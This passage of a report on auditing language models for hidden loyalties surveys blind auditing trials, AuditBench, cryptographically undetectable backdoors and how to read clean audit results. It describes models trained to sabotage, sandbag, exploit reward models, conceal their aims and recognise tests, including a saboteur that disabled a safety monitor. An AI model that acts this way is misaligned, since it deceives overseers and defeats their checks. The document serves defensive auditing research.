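A fixed trigger gives an auditor several things to find. The same words recur in the poisoned data, the model may memorise them, and its answers can change abruptly when they appear. The engineer's 3,000 conversations about bids share little except the supplier's name, which also appears in legitimate data. If the name raises the model's probability of choosing one of two bids from 55% to 62%, the entropy of that choice falls only from 0.99 to 0.96 bits, a change the Microsoft scanner would be unlikely to detect.

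Qin, Hua and colleagues studied backdoors triggered by a situation, such as the year being 2028, and assumed the auditor already knew the harmful behaviour. They searched for changes to the model's activations that would produce the behaviour, then used sparse autoencoder features to interpret those changes. They could identify the trigger in simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An auditor looking for an unknown loyalty would usually know less than they did.

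The imitation method seems the most promising for loyalties, because it doesn't need a fixed phrase and can respond to part of an activation condition. One of Haselhorst and colleagues' models argued for redistributing wealth only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts about education policy and prompts from users claiming to be civil rights lawyers each scored about three standard deviations above average, although neither would reliably trigger the behaviour alone. An auditor who saw both kinds of prompt near the top of the list could try combining them.

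But the method works only if the behaviour is absent from the conversations that the imitator learns from. Almost every request to the bid-comparing model involves bids, so an imitator trained on real customer requests would learn to favour the supplier too, and the difference would disappear. If the auditor trained the imitator on general conversation instead, every prompt about bids might score highly, because the suspect model has had special training on bids. She could deal with this by comparing prompts about bids that differ only in the supplier's name and checking whether one supplier scores higher than the rest.

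Broad loyalties may be easier to find by testing behaviour than narrow ones. A fixed trigger is nearly impossible to hit by chance, but its effect is often obvious. A broad loyalty such as the supplier bias appears in ordinary work, so an auditor will encounter it constantly, but she can recognise it only by comparing many similar cases. A narrow loyalty presents both difficulties because it appears rarely and each biased answer can look reasonable. None of the studies of these search methods included a model trained to advance someone's interests.

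## How often auditors find planted behaviour in blind trials

In a *blind auditing trial*, usually called an auditing game by researchers, one team plants a behaviour in a model and a second team examines the model without knowing what the first team did. This is closer to a real audit than most of the tests described so far, in which the researchers already knew what they had planted.

Results vary widely. In one trial, an Anthropic researcher correctly classified all five models as sabotaging or clean. In another, a team at the UK's AI Security Institute judged only one model correctly out of five that colleagues had built to mislead it. In the largest trial, an AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the planted behaviour in about a third of its attempts.

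### What a blind trial measures

Researchers test a probe by giving it prompts they have already labelled as triggering or ordinary and counting its mistakes. An auditor has to choose a tool, decide which prompts to use it on, notice one odd result among thousands of ordinary ones and work out what explains it. She can fail at any of these steps, even with a tool that did well in its own test. A blind trial tests the whole investigation. If the organisers include models with no planted behaviour, it also shows how often auditors raise false alarms.

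In some trials, auditors know what kind of misbehaviour to look for and have to sort the models that have it from those that don't. In others, they know only that something is probably there and have to name the behaviour. Naming is closer to the search for a secret loyalty when nobody suspects a particular principal, and a good score at sorting is only weak evidence that auditors can do it.

### The hidden-objective trial of 2025

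Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known naming trial, published in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a language model using a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models make systematic errors, and a language model can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting these errors, and then to conceal it.

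Four teams of people looked for the objective. The three with access to the model and its training data found it, but the fourth, which had only black-box access, didn't. This is direct evidence for Casper and colleagues' view that auditors need more than black-box access, because the fourth team had the same access as most outside auditors.

But only one team lacked access to the model's internals and training data. If all four teams had been equally well equipped and exactly one was bound to fail, there would have been a one in four chance that it was this one. The successful teams also had both kinds of access, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

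The training data may have been unusually helpful to auditors. Marks and colleagues planted the behaviour partly by training on documents that described it, so an auditor who searched the data could find the behaviour explained there. The engineer's 3,000 conversations about bids contain no such description, and an auditor would have to infer the supplier bias from the pattern of judgements.

#### An AI investigator repeats the trial

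People can take part in a trial like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI system can start afresh each time. In July 2025 Bricken and colleagues built an *investigator agent*, an AI system that runs an audit by itself, and had it repeat the trial. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which read the model's internal activity. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts.

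The agent tended to stick to its first idea. When Bricken and colleagues ran many agents in parallel and had another layer of the system combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Combining findings is also hard. Ten independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to pick out the right answer.

Because the trial was repeatable, Bricken and colleagues could also compare tools. Anthropic names interpretability and *semantic search* as key to success. Semantic search finds training documents by meaning instead of exact wording. In one example, the agent used interpretability to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. So interpretability alone probably doesn't explain the human teams' success.

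The agent's scores may overstate how well it would do on a new case, since its designers used the same trial to develop it. Some of its failures were also unlike a person's, such as losing track of its own work during a long investigation, so its results may not show which tools would help people most.

### The sandbagging trial and its false alarms

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which one team at the UK's AI Security Institute built models that deliberately did badly on tests and another team tried to identify them. The institute modelled the design on Anthropic's trial and says the two teams' work covered ten detection methods.

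The red team built five versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. Two were sandbaggers, which scored at least 10 percentage points lower on some test unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were clean, but the red team was allowed to give them odd habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The auditors (the blue team) were three or four people who knew they were looking for sandbagging. To win, they had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each clean model at most 50%, with evidence a referee could follow.

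In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use linear probes for deception, but couldn't train the models. They caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three clean models. They therefore got one of the five models right, and would have got three right by calling them all clean.

Most of the false alarms came from reading transcripts and trying prompts, because the odd habits made clean models look suspicious. The missed sandbagger had learned to copy a weaker model's answers, so its mistakes looked like a lack of ability. Probes did better and correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagger across many tests. But the double negatives also triggered the probes, and the auditors had trouble deciding how far to trust them.

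In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed the one they had missed. Some clean models also improved, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. The auditors still classified only two of the five correctly.

The training worked on every sandbagger in the trial, whether or not anyone had identified it first, which helps a developer who only wants the sandbagging gone. A hidden loyalty is harder to remove this way because a task like comparing bids can have several reasonable answers, whereas the tests in the trial had clearly correct answers to train towards.

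The trial had ten models, including five easier ones from a practice round, and only one team of auditors, so Taylor and colleagues don't offer a detection rate. They also tried further methods after the answers were known, but warn that success at that stage is weak evidence that the auditors could have won. Their red team trained the bad behaviour in directly, as a malicious developer might, so the models never needed to write out reasoning about it that an auditor could read.

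### A successful audit of open saboteurs

Auditors do much better when a model doesn't try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two clean versions. Like a secretly loyal model, the saboteurs treated one company's work differently from other people's, but they had not been trained to evade an audit.

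An internal version of Petri, the automated auditing tool, produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 scenarios. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the models using the tool's reports. He classified all five correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for both clean models.

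The automated auditor alone would have caught one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but its overall summary and average scores did not show this. The clean models in this trial also misbehaved fairly often, in scattered ways, which hid the difference between them and the saboteurs. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores. Anyone who commissions an automated audit should therefore ask for those conversations as well as the averages.

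The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch. A model that quietly favours one supplier would probably produce no single conversation as damning as those Bowman found, which included one where a model stopped a safety monitor from crashing by making it detect nothing.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models, where earlier trials had used a handful. The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of Llama 3.3. The behaviours range from obvious habits, such as flattering every user, to narrow ones, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. One, labelled Secret Loyalty, is a "subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions".

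The four versions of each behaviour come from two ways of planting it and two ways of hiding it:

- **Planting.** Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour, such as reports of fictional tests in which evaluators had observed it.
- **Hiding.** Many models confessed readily at first. Sheshadri and colleagues found that those trained on documents did so in about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations in about 9%. The researchers trained some models to imitate answers with the confession edited out. They trained the others on both kinds of answer, with the edited ones marked as good and the confessions as bad. This second method worked better.

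The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could hold ordinary conversations with the audited model in all 13 set-ups, and had one extra tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours. The attempt counted as a success if another AI judged that any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each set-up 16 times on each audited model.

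| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, letting the model write the user's message, or letting it continue raw text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Letting the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing up to 100 prompts at a time | 58.0% |
| Letting the model write the user's message, with the same help | 53.2% |
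| Writing the start of the answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| The 50 most suspicious conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| A steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

The three questioning techniques made a difference only when a helper model produced the prompts in bulk. Petri scored low partly because its standard scenarios mostly give a model chances for dramatic sabotage and weren't written to test for these 14 behaviours.

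Success rates varied widely between behaviours around the 35.5% average. With chat alone, the investigator found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but its habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17. Repeating an audit therefore helps less than the average suggests. Five attempts would find a behaviour 89% of the time if each had an independent 35.5% chance, but in practice repeated attempts mostly find the easy behaviours again and keep missing the hard ones. Each attempt also gives the auditor as many as ten more guesses to check.

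#### Why the training method mattered

The models' training affected the success rate as much as the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which learned the behaviour from documents and learned by imitation to hide it. It was 22.2% on the hardest group, which learned the behaviour from conversations and learned to hide it through the stronger method. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

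The best tool worked mainly on models trained on documents. Letting the model continue raw text with a helper's prompts succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts on the two document groups. The overall average was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. That figure is more relevant to the bid-comparing model, because the engineer trained it on conversations. The tool may do better on document-trained models because they can repeat the thousands of documents they have read about their own behaviour, while models trained on example conversations have no such text to repeat.

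White-box tools helped only on the easiest group:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to hide it | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Conversations | Imitation | About the same, near 34% |
| Documents | Good and bad examples | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Good and bad examples | 3.8 points worse |

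These are averages over five tools. Activation oracles and one kind of steering were the most useful, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little overall. But a generally weak tool can still supply a decisive clue. Some of the easiest models were sceptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. The investigator found this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features about AI governance and regulation. Activation oracles raised the figure to 14, and two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

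#### The models loyal to Russia

The Secret Loyalty models are the closest match to the subject of this audit. Sheshadri and colleagues report that ordinary prompting often failed to bring out this behaviour, which left the investigator with nothing to identify. They also used two of the four Secret Loyalty models while developing their tools, so any success on those two may overstate how well the tools would find a new loyalty. Neither 58.0% nor even 35.5% is therefore a reliable estimate of an auditor's chance of finding a hidden loyalty.

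Tests on models that flatter only Anthropic's researchers offer more hope of detecting narrow loyalties, which also show up in only one kind of situation. The investigator rarely found the flattery through chat alone, and no white-box tool helped. When it had the model write many user messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. However, both models had learned to hide it through the weaker training method.

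Lamerton and Roger found nothing with the same technique unless the auditor knew which politician the model served. One possible reason is that they collected only 30 answers per model with each technique, while the AuditBench tool could try 100 openings at once. Another is that users state their employer in a few words, whereas extreme political views can appear in many forms.

### How investigators waste good evidence

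AuditBench also tested each tool without the investigator. In one test, an AI judge that knew the planted behaviour decided whether the tool's output contained a useful clue. Tools that did well here often failed to improve the investigator's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Investigators made poor use of their tools. In two thirds of the attempts where they could let the model continue raw text, they never did. When they could write the start of the model's answer, they often chose words the model would have used anyway, which defeats the purpose. The helper model solved much of this problem by writing the prompts for them.

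Tools also distracted the investigators. Those that read Petri's summaries asked the suspect model about a third as many questions as the others did, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Investigators with the summaries caught models that defer to mistaken users in 41 attempts, compared with 17 without them, but they caught the animal-welfare models in 37 attempts, down from 60. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have.

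Investigators sometimes misinterpreted the right evidence. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the tests' expected answers into the code. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of programming competitions, but the investigators responded with general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the planted behaviour was to become more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this pattern, but the investigators took it for flattery.

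Checking a suggested explanation is much easier than thinking of one. If the auditor of the bid-comparing model used an autoencoder and found a feature for excusing late deliveries, she might conclude that the model is too lenient with everyone and never compare how it treats different suppliers. A second reader who sees the raw evidence but not her theory might think to make that comparison, and this second reading takes little work compared with the rest of the audit.

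### Whether auditors need white-box access after all

The results of the hidden-objective trial and AuditBench are mostly compatible if we distinguish between access to the weights, access to the training data and the use of interpretability tools. Without those distinctions, the hidden-objective trial seems to show that white-box access is necessary, while AuditBench seems to show that black-box tools work best.

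The human teams that succeeded in the 2025 trial had the training data. None of AuditBench's 13 set-ups included a search of the training data, so the benchmark can't show how much one would have helped. The set-ups also didn't let the investigator train the suspect model further or compare it with its original version.

AuditBench's white-box result applies to particular tools used by a small AI model. Three of the five tools read the suspect model's activations on the same 50 general questions, such as what its goal was. A behaviour that appears only in discussions of foreign policy may leave little trace in those activations. Recording activations during such discussions might work better.

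Some of the most effective techniques need access to the weights but don't involve interpretability. In the sandbagging trial, the best detection method was further training. Another example is *introspection adapters*, small sets of extra weights that make a model report behaviours it has learned. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that one outperformed every white-box and black-box tool on AuditBench, with the same standard investigator. An auditor who can only send messages to a model can't add weights to it.

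The successful black-box tools also need functions that an ordinary chat window lacks. A developer could provide these without releasing the weights, and an audit contract should name each one.

White-box access includes everything that black-box access allows, so AuditBench gives no reason to refuse it. It does suggest that an auditor with a limited budget should start with prompts produced in bulk and a search of the training data, and examine the model's internals once these have given her something specific to look for.

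### How realistic the planted behaviours are

Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted behaviour a *model organism*. Auditors' success rate on model organisms applies to real cases only to the extent that the planted behaviour resembles what a real attacker would plant.

AuditBench's models may be too easy to audit because each went through a narrow round of extra training, which tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations. For the models trained on conversations, half of the initial examples showed the planted behaviour, compared with 0.5% for the bid-comparing model.

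Investigators may also find nothing in some models because those models rarely show their planted behaviour, rather than because of a fault in the tool. The researchers found that all 56 models showed it more strongly than the unaltered Llama. But *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 AuditBench models, with an unaltered Qwen model of 14 billion weights as the control. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and exceed the control's rate by more than 20 percentage points. Only seven of the 13 passed.

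Planting a behaviour can also have side effects. In the first version of AuditBench, many of the models trained on pairs of good and bad examples sometimes went on to invent the user's reply after answering. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to faulty training data, in which an average of 11.2% of the pairs had a user's message in place of the model's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. An auditor could have used such a fault to tell that a model had been altered without learning anything about the planted behaviour. Trial organisers therefore need to check for accidental clues before they trust a high detection rate.

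The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model and was probably weaker than a real auditor would be. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators to waste less evidence. The later test of introspection adapters used the same investigator, so it doesn't show how much better a stronger one would do. The main results also come from a single base model, and the tools may perform differently on others.

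A more basic limitation of AuditBench for anyone who must sign an audit report is that every model in it has a planted behaviour, so an investigator loses nothing by always naming ten behaviours. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) allows its AI auditor to answer that a model has no hidden behaviour, but also instructs it to commit to the most likely one "even if the evidence is weak". That may be sensible for comparing methods, but a human auditor who followed the same instruction would accuse innocent developers.

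A developer or buyer can get more relevant figures by running its own small trial, as Anthropic did with its saboteurs. For the bid-comparing model, a separate team could train several copies to favour different suppliers, with planted conversations making up 0.5% of the data, and mix them with clean copies that had the same amount of extra training. The auditor would examine all the copies without knowing which were biased, using the methods and hours planned for the real audit. If she missed most of the biased copies, the buyer would know before paying for the real audit that it was unlikely to find such a bias.

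## What an auditor can conclude when the tests find nothing

Suppose the auditor of the bid-comparing model runs every test she can and finds nothing. She can report which tests she ran and how often they catch deliberately planted behaviours, but she can't report that the model is free of hidden loyalties. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors escape every practical test. Their strongest proofs don't cover ordinary language models, but auditors' existing tests miss many planted behaviours in practice.

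### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly. This backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows at a manageable rate as the model gets larger.

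"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories, without an auditor being able to find it through queries. An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs can't find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. This result assumes only that *one-way functions* exist. These are calculations that are easy to do and infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. An auditor with the weights might notice that someone had altered the model, but she still couldn't find an input that sets off the backdoor.

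Hiding a backdoor from an auditor who has the weights is much harder, and the proofs cover far fewer models. One proof applies to random Fourier feature networks, in which the first layer is random and only the last is trained. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The other applies to simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights and assumes that finding a faint pattern in random data is hard. Under these assumptions, an auditor with both the weights and the training data can't tell whether either kind of model has a backdoor.

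In these white-box results, the trainer uses the agreed data and procedure and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. An auditor who checked the data and the code would therefore also have to check where the random numbers came from.

### How far the proofs reach

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why the white-box proofs don't apply to ordinary models. The proofs rely on knowing the random distribution that an honest model's weights come from, and nobody can write down that distribution for a model after long training. The paper claims to extend the proofs to pre-trained classifiers.

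*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) extended white-box undetectability to networks with many layers. The result requires a random, frozen first layer and later layers that never magnify or shrink differences between inputs too much. Language models don't meet the first condition because all their layers are normally trained. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same, which is quite different from making the model serve a principal.

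Another line of work does cover language models, but it depends on scrambling programs so that nobody can work out how they function. Bogdanov and colleagues describe these methods as far from practical. The proof behind this work also requires even the honest models to contain scrambled circuits, which ordinary models don't have.

These are all worst-case results. They show that a sufficiently skilled attacker could build such a backdoor in a certain kind of model, but not that an engineer who adds conversations to a training set has built one. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that the engineer can't have built one if the model gets information about the trigger rule only from the labels of the poisoned examples, which show whether the backdoor should act.

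Kaneko argues that training a model to follow a secret rule is a way of learning the rule from labelled examples. An auditor with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could therefore run the same training and learn the rule too. It follows that an attacker could not have planted a rule that is too hard for such an auditor to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule was easy, the attacker's and auditor's success rates rose together as they used more examples. When the rule was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

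This is reassuring about cryptography but does little to help an auditor who has found nothing. She has no labelled examples of the trigger, because she doesn't know whether there is one. Kaneko says that his result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, and that detecting whether a backdoor exists is a separate problem.

Broad loyalties are also harder to conceal in this way. The 2022 definition requires inputs that trigger the backdoor to be vanishingly rare in ordinary data, since the altered model would otherwise behave differently in ordinary use. So a model that favours one supplier in everyday tenders can't be undetectable in the cryptographic sense, although an auditor might still miss the bias. The coding model that leaves out a password check after a nine-character comment is closer to what the theory describes.

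### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove backdoors without detecting them. The paper compares this to handwashing, which people do without checking for germs because it is harmless if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add 8 and 5 safely, the user picks a random number, say 6. She has the program compute 8 + 6 and 5 − 6, then add the results, 14 and −1. She repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result. An attacker who had corrupted the answer to 8 + 5 would gain nothing, because the program is never given that sum.

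The method works because addition has a known structure that lets the user replace one question with several random ones. The proofs for machine learning models similarly require the correct answers to closely follow certain mathematical patterns, such as a linear formula, though they don't require the model to be honest. These results are presented as preliminary, and they don't cover the bid-comparing model because nobody has a formula for the best bid.

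A buyer could replace each supplier's name with a neutral label before the model reads the bids. This would stop a bias that depends on the name from affecting the result, even if no one had detected it. It might fail if the model recognised the supplier from its products or writing style. Hiding names is also less practical for a general assistant, which often needs to know whom a document is about.

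Another option is to look for backdoors while the model is in use. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a defender who has the model and must decide whether a particular input is a trigger. They assume the attacker has to make the backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger. They show that the defender can detect the trigger efficiently if the model belongs to a class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the much wider class of all reasonably sized circuits. Monitoring a model in use could therefore catch backdoors that an inspection before release missed, but it has no general guarantee either.

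### Models that recognise the audit

Someone who plants a behaviour may know which methods auditors use. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Either problem can make a test less sensitive than researchers measured it to be.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers showed the models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked short questions such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The AUROC ranged from 76% to 89%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Within each company's family, the newest model did best. The study measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they then change their behaviour.

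In August 2026 the nonprofit Transluce reported that frontier models answered the same tasks differently depending on who they thought they were talking to. Krywko reports that the differences were small on average, but answers to employees of AI laboratories tended to be more cautious. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this no longer appears in the reasoning of newer models.

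At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation, according to an Anthropic document cited in Kaplan (2026), *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The forum essay *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research and complains that Anthropic treated the episode as a footnote. The episode did deserve more attention, because a reader who sees only that an evaluator reported no problems could think the model had passed when the test had failed.

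### What a clean result does to the odds

Suppose that 1% of models like the one under audit have a planted loyalty. A test catches half of them and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. These figures are invented, and nobody has data on how common planted loyalties are. Among 10,000 such models, 100 would be loyal and 9,900 clean:

- The test flags 50 loyal models and 495 clean ones. A flagged model therefore has a 50 in 545 chance of being loyal, or about 9%.
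- It passes 50 loyal models and 9,405 clean ones. A model that passes has a 50 in 9,455 chance of being loyal, or about 0.5%.

The general formula for a model that passes is

P(loyal | pass) = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

where *p* is the chance of a loyalty before the test, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The next table keeps *f* at 5% and changes the other two.

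| Chance before the test | Catch rate | Chance after a pass | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.9% | 2% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 15% |
| 20% | 10% | 19% | 33% |
| 20% | 50% | 12% | 71% |
| 20% | 90% | 3% | 82% |

If a test catches half of all hidden loyalties, a pass only cuts a small estimated risk roughly in half. If the test catches just 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, a pass doesn't change the estimate. This could happen if a model with a hidden loyalty recognised every test and behaved like a clean one.

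The conclusion depends on the starting estimate as much as on the test. A ministry that has heard rumours about the engineer might start at a 20% chance that the model is secretly loyal, and a pass would only lower that to 12%. An auditor should therefore report how well her tests perform and let readers apply their own starting estimates. She should also treat a first alarm as a reason for more tests, since ten out of eleven alarms are false in the 1% example.

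#### Why published success rates don't fit the formula

An AuditBench success rate, such as the 35.5% for ordinary chat, isn't a good estimate of *c*, because an attacker wouldn't choose from the benchmark's list of behaviours. The benchmark also contains no clean models, so it can't be used to estimate *f*.

Success rates vary greatly between test models, even for AI investigators from the same project. Anthropic reports that one of its agents uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models, compared with the 13% success rate in the hidden-objective trial. A catch rate depends on both the test and the kind of planted behaviour, so an auditor cannot infer from either figure how often her own test would find a supplier bias.

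#### Tests that share a blind spot

If two tests each miss half of all loyalties and their misses are independent, both will miss a quarter of loyalties. Ten such tests would all miss only about one in 1,000. An auditor who multiplied miss rates this way could claim near certainty after running ten mediocre tests.

Now suppose that 40% of loyalties appear only in situations that none of the tests includes, and that each test independently catches five sixths of the rest. Each test alone still misses half of all loyalties (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5). But two tests together now miss about 42% (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/36), and adding more such tests can't bring that below 40%.

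Different tests can miss the same loyalty because they use the same list of suppliers, because the model recognises all of them as tests, or because they compare the model with an earlier copy that already had the loyalty. An auditor will probably learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as a search of the training data, than from another set of questions. To find out how often two tests fail together, she can run both on the same models with planted loyalties and count how many both miss.

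### Measuring the audit with planted behaviours

An auditor could estimate her own catch rate *c* and false-alarm rate *f* by running a blind trial on copies of the audited model, some with a planted loyalty and some clean. The closest published example is the trial in which Treutlein and colleagues planted saboteurs. Their auditor caught all three saboteurs and cleared both clean models, but with so few models, the catch rate could be as low as 37% and the false-alarm rate as high as 78%, each at one-sided 95% confidence. To show a catch rate of at least 90% at the same confidence, an auditor would have to catch 29 out of 29.

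The trial also showed that the auditor could have given the models the start of a sentence to complete. Given "The next time I'm deployed," one saboteur continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. An auditor who learns this technique from a planted model can add it to the tests before examining the real one. Treutlein and colleagues recommend that future trials use subtler sabotage and models that hide their aims or recognise tests. For the bid-comparing model, this would mean planting copies that behave fairly when a conversation looks like an audit.

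Kaplan adapts a similar idea from laboratory measurement to detect changes in a model's behaviour after release. A laboratory checks a scale by weighing the same object twice and then weighing known weights. His method compares two samples of the same model's answers, which should show no difference, and then tests copies given known "doses" of harmful training. When the method finds no change, the result includes how large a change could have gone unnoticed.

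Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, on medical advice with increasing shares of subtly harmful examples. With reasoning switched on, their answers looked no worse than those of a copy trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training examples were harmful. With reasoning switched off, their answers got steadily worse as the share grew. An auditor who tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, could have found nothing wrong with most of these copies. The study used two small models and didn't plant any loyalties, but testing with reasoning both on and off is an easy precaution.

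An auditor of the bid-comparing model could likewise plant the supplier bias in copies of the model at several strengths. She might catch nearly every copy in which the bias raises the supplier's chance of winning by 15 percentage points, but few in which it raises that chance by three. The buyer would then know what size of bias a clean result makes unlikely.

The loyalties planted in these trials may be easier to find than a real attacker's, as with any model organism. The "clean" copies also come from the model under audit, so if that model is already loyal to a supplier, they will be too, and an alarm on one of them may be correct. The auditor should investigate such alarms before counting them as false. The developer must keep the copies with planted loyalties away from its release systems and delete them after the trials, because each is a working example of the attack.

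### Three sentences for an audit report

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) recommends tying every claim about a model's alignment to the level of evidence that supports it. An audit report on the bid-comparing model might contain any of these three sentences, which need very different evidence:

| Sentence | Evidence it needs | Is it true of the engineer's model? | Can an auditor support it now? |
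|---|---|---|---|
| "The developer followed its procedures." | Logs, sign-offs, interviews, and some changes traced from start to finish | Yes | Yes |
| "These tests, with these measured detection rates, found no hidden loyalty." | A record of the tests and the exact model, and results on planted and clean copies | Yes, if the tests missed the bias | Yes, if someone has measured the rates |
| "The model has no hidden loyalty." | Tests of every possible beneficiary and situation, or a complete understanding of what the weights do | No | No |

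The auditor's statement about the developer's procedures is the easiest to support, but also the easiest to misread. A buyer may think it describes the model, so the auditor should state next to it whether anyone tested the model.

No auditor can currently support the third sentence. Audit tests cover a tiny share of possible inputs, and no existing tool can list all of a model's aims. Even in the example with a 90% catch rate, about one in a thousand models that passed would still have a hidden loyalty.

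After enough comparisons, the auditor may be able to make the narrower claim that, for these suppliers and these kinds of tender, swapping one supplier's name for another changed the chance of winning by less than a stated amount. A ministry that uses the model only for such tenders may not need to know much more, provided the model behaves the same way outside the test.

Here is how the middle sentence might look in full, again with invented figures:

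> The auditor tested the model with fingerprint A and system prompt B from 2 to 20 March, with reasoning on and off. She swapped the names of 12 suppliers across five kinds of tender and found no unexplained preference. In a blind trial, the same procedure caught 14 of 20 copies of the model trained to favour one supplier by about seven percentage points, and flagged 1 of 20 clean copies. The developer did not provide the training logs for January. Her finding does not cover other beneficiaries or tasks, and it no longer applies if the weights, system prompt or routing change.

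With 14 catches in 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 46% and 88%. A reader who initially put the chance of a hidden loyalty or backdoor at 1%, and who trusted the 5% false-alarm rate, would lower that estimate to about 0.3% using the observed 70% catch rate, or about 0.6% using 46%. The finding's last sentence states when it expires, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

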